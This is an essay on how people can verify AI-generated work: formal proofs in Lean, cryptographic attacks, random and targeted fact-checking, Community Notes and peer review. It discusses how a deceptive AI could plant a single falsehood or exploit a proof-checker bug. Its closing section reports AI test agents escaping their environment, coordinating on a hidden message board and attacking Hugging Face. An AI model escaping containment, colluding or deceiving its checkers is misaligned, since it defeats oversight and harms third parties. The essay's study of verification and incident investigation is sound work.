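Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is one that equals k + k for some whole number k. If the two numbers are k + k and m + m, their sum can be rearranged as (k + m) + (k + m), which fits the definition. A textbook might skip the rearrangement, but the proof assistant Lean requires a justification for every step. Lean turns the author's text into a full record of the steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

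In the talk *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's chief architect stresses that the kernel, the program that checks proofs, is small and that users can export a proof and check it independently. A deceptive AI system gains nothing by making its proof long or persuasive, because neither affects whether the kernel accepts it. People still have to run the checker and read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

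### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Reading the statement matters because a small slip can change its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2026) gives a version that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

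Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it, so someone would notice the slip when they tried. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author writes "some n" instead of "every n": for all positive a, b and c, there is some n of at least 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This has a short proof. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so a⁴ + b⁴ is less than c × (a³ + b³), which is c⁴. The equation therefore fails for n = 3 or n = 4. The kernel would accept this proof, and a press release could truthfully describe it as computer-checked, but the proof wouldn't establish Fermat's theorem.

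The Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves more than that, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it proves the conjecture.

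### Fermat's Last Theorem

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026 proves the right statement. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, quotes all four lines of the statement, and someone with no training in number theory can follow them. The statement covers every exponent from 3 up and requires a, b and c to be greater than zero.

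The proof behind those four lines is more than 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely autonomously, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it.

Checking the proof requires running its 13 million lines of code, but not reading them. Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, ran out of memory when he tried. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the code until he saw it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's entire mathematics library. Buzzard also ran comparator, a program that tests whether code proves a given statement, and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof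 checked out. Borrowing a computer from the company whose work he was checking isn't ideal, but the code is public and anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the test.

The code's main argument works only for prime exponents from 17 up, and the smaller ones need separate proofs. A reader who has checked the statement doesn't need to know this, because the statement covers every exponent from 3 up and the kernel would reject a proof that left one out.

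The work exposed no mistake in the human proof. Buzzard, who was already 99.9% sure of that proof, says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the formalization. The formalization also doesn't certify every published paper behind the theorem. Asher had one AI agent compare parts of the code with the papers and another challenge the first agent's findings. Some results in the code were narrower than those in the papers or used different definitions, but none of the differences he investigated established an error in the code or the papers.

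### The classification of finite simple groups

A much longer proof, about finite simple groups, did turn out to contain errors. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the full list of them consists of some infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The proof that the list is complete took about 100 mathematicians and roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

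The statement of this theorem is much harder to check than Fermat's, because it refers to every group on the list and Lean's standard library doesn't yet define most of the sporadic ones. Buzzard estimates that the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, or one for every 7,700 in the proof. At a minute per line, an expert would still need 93 hours to check them. AI systems wrote these definitions too. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

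He thinks the proof in Axiom's code is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, were wrong, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and the kernel would reject any proof of it. But the kernel can't detect a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but trivial. A person with only a few hours to check the definitions should therefore look for ones that are too broad.

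Most errors in the published proof were minor, such as typos or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a claim in a 1986 proof by John Walter fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the published proof was wrong.

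The flaw had been in print for 40 years, but once someone names PSL₂(49), an expert can work through that one group and confirm that the claim fails. This supports Leike's view that people can confirm a flaw more easily than find it.

### When the kernel has a bug

A formal proof is only as reliable as the kernel that checks it, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted only because the proof exploited the bug. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction three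 days later and reported it, and the developers released a fix within an hour or so.

Accepting a proof of a contradiction is the worst failure a proof checker can have, because anything follows from a contradiction. According to Lean's release notes (2026), comparator would not have stopped an attacker from using the bug. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The developers have since fixed both.

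The episode shows that a malicious proof is possible, but trusting a kernel is still very different from trusting an AI judge. A kernel is small enough for experts to read, and other programmers can write their own from the same logical rules. After a bug is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version. A deceptive system would usually need to find a separate bug in each of two independent kernels to fool both, whereas AI judges often make the same mistakes even when no one is trying to fool them.

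### An attack that runs and one that can't

Some results are easy to confirm without a formal proof because people can watch them work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found, and gives the time and cost of each. One attack is on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other is on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, and works only against a simplified version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling.

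| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | About 60 hours, including development and verification | About a week |
| Cost of using the model | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| How people check it | Run the code on a weakened version for a few hours | Work through the mathematics |
| Time people needed to gain confidence | Not given, but "much easier to verify" | Nearly a month for two researchers |

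The HAWK attack reduced the estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that the attack's discoverers can send the code to anyone who doubts the result. The doubter can then check whether the code recovers secret keys and signs messages of their choice.

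The AES attack can't be demonstrated in practice because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Anthropic claims the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, and the only way to test that is to follow the argument. Anthropic's researchers, who weren't experts in cryptography, spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the attack and write the paper.

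Checking the AES attack therefore took about four times as long as finding it, but it may have cost less. At an assumed $150 an hour, 300 hours of a researcher's time would cost $45,000, less than half the bill for the model. Experts might also have needed fewer hours. But AI work tends to get cheaper each year, while training a cryptographer takes years, so checking will probably become a larger share of the cost.

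Green thinks checking is already the bottleneck, because he finds models even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. He says a Lean proof could help with claims like the one about AES, but experts would often have to check that its statement was worded correctly. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, expects checking to become harder as AI systems use up the easy problems and people's understanding of the surrounding field declines, but he offers no measurements. Anthropic's experience is consistent with his prediction. Its researchers had spent the vast majority of their time over the previous few months verifying Claude's results.

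### Findings that nobody outside can check

Anthropic could safely publish the HAWK attack because no one was using HAWK yet, but it later had to deal with weaknesses in systems already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

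The public can't check any of this and must rely on the agencies that know more, but those agencies have described the danger in different ways. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both may be true, because a serious weakness can take years to exploit, but readers can't tell without knowing which algorithms are affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, takes the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. That inference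 is reasonable, but it depends on the companies' word.

The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought forward their own switch to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. That would be an expensive step if they were bluffing. But the companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models, and the NSA once put a backdoor in a standard, so none of this evidence is as good as code that a sceptic can run.

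There is still a strong case for secrecy, because attackers could use a published method at once, while banks, governments and websites might need years to replace their encryption. But secrecy protects them only until someone else finds the same weaknesses, and the companies note that American labs are not the only ones doing research. It also prevents outside cryptographers from looking for mistakes or advising people on which systems to fix first. I think withholding a method is justified when publishing it would cause harm that no quick repair could prevent, but that the people withholding it should say when they expect to publish, which the joint statement does not do.

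Meanwhile, the companies could prove parts of their claim without giving away the method. They could publish a hash of each research paper, a fingerprint of the text that doesn't reveal it. When the papers came out, readers could compute the hashes themselves and compare them. A match would show that the companies had those papers in December, but not that the papers were right.

If an attack is practical to run, its discoverer can also demonstrate it by solving a challenge set by someone else. For example, if a company claims it can factor large numbers quickly, an outsider can multiply two large primes and send the company only the product to factor. A public challenge would reveal which algorithm was weak, so the company might prefer a private one, set by cryptographers from several countries who would report only the result. Such a challenge would have worked for HAWK but not for AES.

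A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone has a solution without revealing it. Suppose a person has solved a sudoku and wants to convince a doubter without giving the answer away:

1. The solver lays three cards with the same digit on every square, face up where the puzzle prints a digit and face down elsewhere.
2. For each row, column and box, the doubter takes one card from each of its nine squares, choosing among the cards at random and without looking at the hidden ones.
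3. The solver shuffles each pile of nine and turns it over.

If every pile contains the digits 1 to 9, the doubter has good evidence that the solution is right, but the shuffling has hidden where each digit was. The doubter can repeat the procedure to make successful cheating as unlikely as they want. In principle, a company could use the same idea to show that it has a formal proof that a particular algorithm can be broken in a stated number of steps, without revealing the method. For a proof with millions of lines, this would probably be a large engineering project.

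### Rerunning a data analysis

Most public questions depend on data, not mathematics, and rerunning an analysis repeats any mistakes in it. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1%. Politicians cited their work to argue for spending cuts. Rerunning the spreadsheet would have given −0.1% again. In 2013, the graduate student Thomas Herndon and two colleagues examined the spreadsheet's formulas and found that one had left out five countries. They also objected to the exclusion of some years and to how the analysis weighted countries, and they calculated average growth of 2.2% instead. Anyone could confirm the error in the formula, but economists can reasonably disagree about the weighting.

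Many published results can be reproduced and still have problems. In 2024, the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported on 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. They fully reproduced more than 85% of the results from the authors' materials. But they found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, and only about 70% of the results held up when they varied the analysis.

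AI systems have become very good at rerunning the code behind published papers. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University built a test called CORE-Bench from 90 papers whose code was known to work, and the best AI agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, the researchers corrected mistakes in the grading, found that Claude Opus 4.5 had completed 95% of those tasks, and declared the test solved.

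Finding errors is harder. In a 2025 study, Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find mistakes in them. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal guidance. Teams with an AI assistant reproduced results about as often as teams without AI, but the success rate of AI-led teams was 57 percentage points lower. Teams without AI also found an average of 0.7 more major errors per team than teams with an AI assistant.

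Those AI systems are now old, and the CORE-Bench scores suggest that current ones would close most of the gap in reproduction. They may also be much better at finding errors, but CORE-Bench doesn't test that. If people still find fewer errors with an assistant than without one, readers may be too confident in a result that an AI-assisted team has reproduced.

Patient records and private conversations with chatbots usually can't be published, so only people with special access can even rerun an analysis of them.

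### Which public questions fit

Formal proofs and computations can settle a question only if people can define it exactly. The table gives some examples.

| Question | What a checker can run | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | A formal proof | Whether the statement and definitions mean what they should |
| Does this program ever give a wrong result? | A formal proof about the code | Whether the specification covers what users need |
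| Can anyone break this cipher? | A working attack, if someone has found one | How much it means if nobody has |
| Did a new law raise wages? | The data and code behind an estimate | Whether the data are sound and something else raised wages |
| Should a company release this AI model? | Tests of particular behaviors | Whether those tests cover the real risks, and which risks are acceptable |

Formal proofs can probably help the public most in software. In his talk, de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used file compression program, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. For compression, a natural specification is that decompressing a compressed file must return the original. A proof of this would cover every possible file, which no amount of testing could do. It wouldn't show that the program was fast, because the specification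 doesn't include speed.

The journalist with a million pages can answer part of the question by computation. A short program could search for every run in which a model reported that a test had passed but the log recorded a failure. If it found none, anyone with the archive could rerun it to confirm that result. But a model that lied about its reasons for an action might leave no such mismatch, and nobody has a definition of deception precise enough to write in Lean.

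## How many claims people can check

A proof assistant can check millions of steps in a day, but most reports consist of ordinary factual claims that somebody has to look up one at a time. A long report may contain hundreds, so people spot-check a sample of them and use it to judge the whole report.

### What random checks find

Suppose a share f of a report's claims are bad. The chance that k randomly chosen claims are all good is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one bad claim is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. In *Cited but Not Verified*, even the best model's citations failed to support about 23% of its claims. A reader who checks ten random claims in such a report has a 93% chance of finding at least one that is unsupported (1 − 0.77¹⁰).

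That assumes the checker notices every bad claim they look at. If they notice only 60%, each check finds one with probability 0.6 × 0.23, or 0.138, and the chance falls to 77%.

Rare errors are much harder to find. If one claim in 500 is false, ten random checks include it 2% of the time. The table again assumes that the checker notices every bad claim they check.

| Bad claims in a report of 500 | Chance that ten random checks include one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
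|---|---|---|
| 115 (23%) | 93% | 12 |
| 25 (5%) | 40% | 56 |
| 5 (1%) | 10% | 225 |
| 1 (0.2%) | 2% | 475 |

Random checks can measure how common careless errors are, but they are bad at catching a single planted falsehood. A deceptive AI system could get 499 claims right and lie only in the one that matters. A checker who notices 60% of bad claims would miss that lie 40% of the time, even after checking all 500.

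Even if someone checks ten random claims and finds no bad ones, as many as 26% of the report's claims could still plausibly be bad. If they check 60 and find none, the share is probably below 5%.

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes a task for which sampling may be the only practical check. An AI system goes through a million PDF files and copies one number from a particular table in each. To check an answer, a person has to repeat the system's work by opening the file, finding the table and reading the number. At five minutes a file, checking everything would take about 83,000 hours. Checking 300 random files would take 25 hours, and if all 300 were right, the error rate would probably be below 1%. An error rate that low may be good enough for calculating an average, but it could still mean almost 10,000 wrong numbers.

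### Checking the load-bearing claims first

People can do much better by checking the load-bearing claims, the ones the conclusion depends on. If a report makes 500 claims but only 12 of them are load-bearing, checking those 12 at ten minutes each takes two hours, compared with 83 hours for the whole report. If one of the 12 is false, a checker who notices 60% of bad claims has a 60% chance of catching it. If the same checker picked 12 claims at random from the whole report, the chance would be 1.4%.

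For a long technical report, the AI system that wrote it may well be what identifies the 12. A deceptive system could leave the false claim off the list. A reader can guard against this by checking whether the conclusion follows from the listed claims alone. Suppose a report concludes that a model is safe to release because it passed four tests, and lists only the four results as claims the conclusion depends on. The conclusion doesn't follow from those results alone, because it also assumes that the model will behave after release as it did in the tests. That assumption belongs on the list, and it is harder to check than any of the results.

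Readers need some knowledge of the subject to spot a gap like this. They can also take a random sample of the supposedly minor claims and ask of each one whether the conclusion would still hold if it were false. If the conclusion often wouldn't hold, the list is unreliable.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, proposes that scientists publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that connects the paper's claims to the evidence and assumptions behind them. The author draws it once, so reviewers don't each have to reconstruct the argument. A blueprint would make it easier to find the claims that the paper's conclusions depend on, but an AI system could omit an assumption from a blueprint as easily as from a list.

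If the AI system reports "none found", the method saves the journalist no reading, because checking that claim means reading every page the system didn't flag.

### What a check costs

Nobody has reliable figures for how long an average fact check takes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, cites reports ranging from hours to weeks. For a short correction to a social media post, it assumes 20 minutes to two hours, with a central estimate of one hour. It values this work at $55.11 an hour, the average rate for professional editing. Comparing a sentence with its source is quicker, and took reviewers in the study by Hirsch and colleagues about ten minutes. Expert work can take far longer. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours validating the attack on seven-round AES.

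Forethought estimates that it would cost one to ten cents for an AI system to examine a social media post. It also estimates the cost of a tool that would flag misleading rhetoric and misused citations in everything a person reads. An hour's reading is about 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per call, the tool would use 3 million tokens for that hour, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, depending on the model.

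| What to check | Person, ten minutes per claim | Person, one hour per claim | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | $9 | $55 | 1–10 cents |
| A report with 500 claims | $4,600 | $27,600 | $5–50 |
| An hour's reading (600 sentences) | $5,500 | $33,100 | $1 to hundreds of dollars |

The first two AI figures assume that checking a claim costs as much as examining a post. Forethought's estimates are also rough and based on late-2025 prices, so only their orders of magnitude mean much. An AI check of a single claim seems to cost about a hundredth to a thousandth as much as ten minutes of a person's time, but using AI to check claims brings back the circularity problem.

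Paying people to check claims is affordable when a conclusion matters enough, but nobody could afford it for every answer a chatbot gives. Checking 500 claims for $4,600 would have added little to the A$440,000 that the Australian government paid Deloitte for its welfare report. If 10,000 people rely on a report, the same check costs 46 cents per reader.

### How Community Notes pools people's judgement

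Community Notes, on the social network X, divides checking among many volunteers. Some write short notes that correct a post or add context, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the system. It predicts each rating by adding four numbers:

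- how favorably people rate notes in general
- how generous this rater is
- how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's
- how helpful the note seems to people regardless of viewpoint

The software finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, and the last of these is the note's score. For example, suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, ratings average 0.4, and raters fall into two political camps. A note has 100 ratings, 80 from one camp and 20 from the other. If all 80 find it helpful and all 20 don't, viewpoint explains most of its success. Its score is 0.1, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for one camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the other. If 80% of each camp find it helpful, its overall approval is still 80%, but its score is 0.4. The real calculation also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

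This makes it hard for one political side to push its notes through. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, since people who usually disagree about politics can still make the same mistake.

R Street's data cover about 33.6 million ratings between September 2025 and March 2026. If each rating took a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, volunteers spent 840,000 hours rating notes, roughly the work of 700 full-time employees over the same period. At ten minutes a claim, they could have used that time to check every claim in 10,000 reports of 500 claims each. Even so, about 80% of the notes people wrote never got a verdict, either because too few people rated them or because their support came mostly from one side.

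### When AI systems write the notes

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people rate them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, describe how an AI writer qualifies. Software tests the writer's latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have links that open, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough of them must resemble notes that people have found helpful. None of these tests checks whether the linked page supports the note, so raters have to judge that themselves. A writer whose notes do well with raters may submit more, up to 500 a day.

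R Street compared the notes that AI systems and people wrote in the first seven months.

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share shown to everyone | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share shown, of notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings per note shown | 304 | 908 |

AI systems write notes at almost no cost, but people still provide 304 ratings per AI-written note that X shows. At a minute and a half each, those ratings take 7.6 hours. Some of that time isn't needed to get a note shown, because people can keep rating a note after it appears. Some also goes to notes that raters considered unnecessary. The most common reason they gave for marking an AI-written note unhelpful was that the post didn't need one, for example because it was a joke.

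In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested whether AI writers do better simply by choosing easier posts. Their own AI writer published 1,614 notes over three months. When they compared notes on the same posts, using only people who had rated all of them, the AI-written notes still scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). But X showed only 13% of the AI-written notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51). A better note can therefore go unshown because people have already given their attention to another one.

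In June 2026, X's own AI writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Per rating, it produced almost four times as many visible notes as all other writers combined. It did this partly by predicting which posts would end up with a note and by deleting its own notes when early ratings were poor, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues were evaluating their own employer's product, but X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check much of this.

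All these results measure what raters found helpful, and none of the three studies tested whether the AI-written notes were accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. Li, De and colleagues warn that AI systems trained to get high ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, and X trains one of its models on this kind of feedback. To show how serious this problem is, people could read the sources for a few hundred visible AI-written notes and check the notes against them, which would take only ten minutes per claim.

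Note writing has also become concentrated in a few accounts. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A blind spot in one of them could now affect a noticeable share of the corrections on X.

AI systems can also create more checking work by revising what people have already checked. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI system drafts and then rewrites in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the rewriting made notes more helpful, but only 1.8% of the new notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. Half of the new notes had five raters or fewer. Each new version needed new ratings, and only 41% of the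 people who rated the first version came back for the second. Any AI-written report that changes after people have checked it would have the same problem.

### Editors, reviewers and fact-checkers

Wikipedia's volunteers face a similar problem but have no rating system to help them decide what to check. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes a suspected bot that wrote several articles and edited other pages in March 2026. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the editors' new guideline, said that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The earlier guideline banned only the use of AI to generate new articles from scratch. The new one is stricter, but editors may still use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the changes.

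A rule like this saves time because editors can remove a text for how it was written, without checking every claim. But they will sometimes remove accurate text, and people who hide their use of AI may avoid the rule.

Ma argues that science used to have a filter of this kind by accident, because writing a plausible paper took so much time and expertise that few people would do it carelessly. AI has greatly reduced the time and expertise needed, but checking whether a paper's evidence supports its claims is still slow. In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint site arXiv stopped accepting survey articles that hadn't passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. This spared the site's moderators by shifting the work of checking the articles to peer reviewers.

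Reviewers were already busy. Balazs Aczel and colleagues estimated in 2021 that researchers had spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, up from about 9,500 in 2020. Much of that growth came from the field's popularity rather than from AI writing. At three reviews per paper and an assumed six hours per review, 21,000 papers require 378,000 hours of reviewing. More authors means more potential reviewers, but if AI lets the same authors write twice as many papers, the number of potential reviewers stays the same.

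Some reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. A conference may therefore appear to have three human checks per paper when it has fewer, which is worse than knowing it has only two.

Professional fact-checking is shrinking. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. In an industry survey reported by PolitiFact, three-quarters of the organisations described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the past year. The main cause is lost funding, including Meta's withdrawal from fact-checking in the US, so new funding could reverse much of the decline.

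### Human checking as the scarce input

Several recent economic models treat human checking as the main limit on what people can gain from AI. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI-driven discovery, shows that when checking costs far more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much checking people can do. Suppose a laboratory has $10,000, and each candidate result costs $1 to generate and $99 to check. The laboratory can afford 100 results. Free generation would raise that to 101, while halving the cost of checking would raise it to 198.

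Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this idea to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of checking a task equals the checker's wage, multiplied by how long the truth takes to emerge, divided by the checker's experience. This cost is low for a program that either runs or crashes and high for a business strategy that may take years to fail. More experienced checkers don't always make checking cheaper. If one has twice the experience but earns three times the wage, the check costs 50% more.

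Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make experienced checkers scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, and companies are giving those parts to AI systems. They also expect companies to skip checks when somebody else would bear the cost of an error. Suppose checking a report costs $4,600, and an error in it would cost the company $1,000 and each of its 10,000 readers $10. The check is worth making for society but not for the company, unless the law makes the company pay for the readers' losses.

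Better AI can also lead people to stop checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide whether to use AI and how carefully to check it, and finds that small changes in ability can cause abrupt shifts from checking to not checking. As a simpler example, suppose an undetected error costs a company $100, and a check that catches every error costs $10. If the AI system is wrong 11% of the time, skipping the check costs $11 on average, so the company checks. If the system improves and is wrong only 9% of the time, skipping the check costs $9 on average, so the company stops checking, and the share of its finished work that contains an error rises from zero to 9%.

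These are theories, and how much they matter depends on how much the supply of checking can grow. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argues that AI's main benefit to public knowledge will be a huge expansion of clerical work such as tracing claims to their sources. If an AI system opened each cited page at the right passage and a person took one minute to read it, checking 500 claims would take about eight hours instead of 83. The person would still have to read the surrounding text for anything that changed the passage's meaning.

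Community Notes offers some evidence for this more hopeful view. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined, even though people still did all the rating. Part of the increase came because fewer ratings went to notes that were likely to fail. R Street estimates that 7,040 AI-written notes in its data lacked enough ratings, and that X could have shown about 6,200 of them if enough people had rated them. But raters increasingly see notes that AI systems predict they will like.

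People can also reuse checks. Li, De and colleagues suggest taking a note that people have approved for one post and attaching it to others that make the same claim, though a poor match could damage trust in the system. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund independent auditors and shared records of AI failures, so that organisations don't each have to rediscover the same errors. For AI-written reports, a shared record could be as simple as a public list of the claims somebody has checked, with the version checked, the source used and the result.

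Such a list would also make it much easier to catch a single planted falsehood. Suppose 50 people each check ten of a report's 500 claims. If they all choose at random, there is a 36% chance that nobody checks the false one. If they use a shared list to divide up the claims, somebody is certain to check it, but may not notice that it is false. With 100 people, every claim could have two checkers. If each checker notices 60% of false claims and their misses are independent, the pair assigned to the planted claim would have an 84% chance of catching it. Each person would spend about 100 minutes checking.

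## An AI incident investigated with AI analysts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators faced the circularity problem in practice because they were relying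 on a model to analyse misconduct it had taken part in.

### Six days on site

The three investigators spent two days at OpenAI in late July, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits in August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and worked mainly from two sets of records. The first contained about 1,300 transcripts, each showing a single agent's actions, the results and the agent's written reasoning. The second contained 1.2 million entries from the message board, which together made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Most of the entries were fragments of files.

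Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the full set would contain about 975 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them, or about 32 working years. Three people reading twelve hours a day for the six days would have finished about four transcripts. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the AI analysts process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read a set of that size in a little over three minutes. The investigation used about $400,000 of API credits to run the models. OpenAI provided the credits for free and did not pay the investigators.

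The investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, such as trying to deceive people or trying to alert them. For each kind, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces, listed the relevant entries, explained each one, and scored its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions with the most notable examples. People read parts of these write-ups and some of the passages cited in them. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the final analysis.

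### What people could check

The investigators could read raw excerpts, including one in which an agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Anyone with the transcript can find that line, see what the agent did next, and confirm that at least one agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds.

Excerpts were often hard to understand without the surrounding text, though. For example, the word "PHASEONE" appeared all over the message board. It was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others, but until their third visit, the investigators thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

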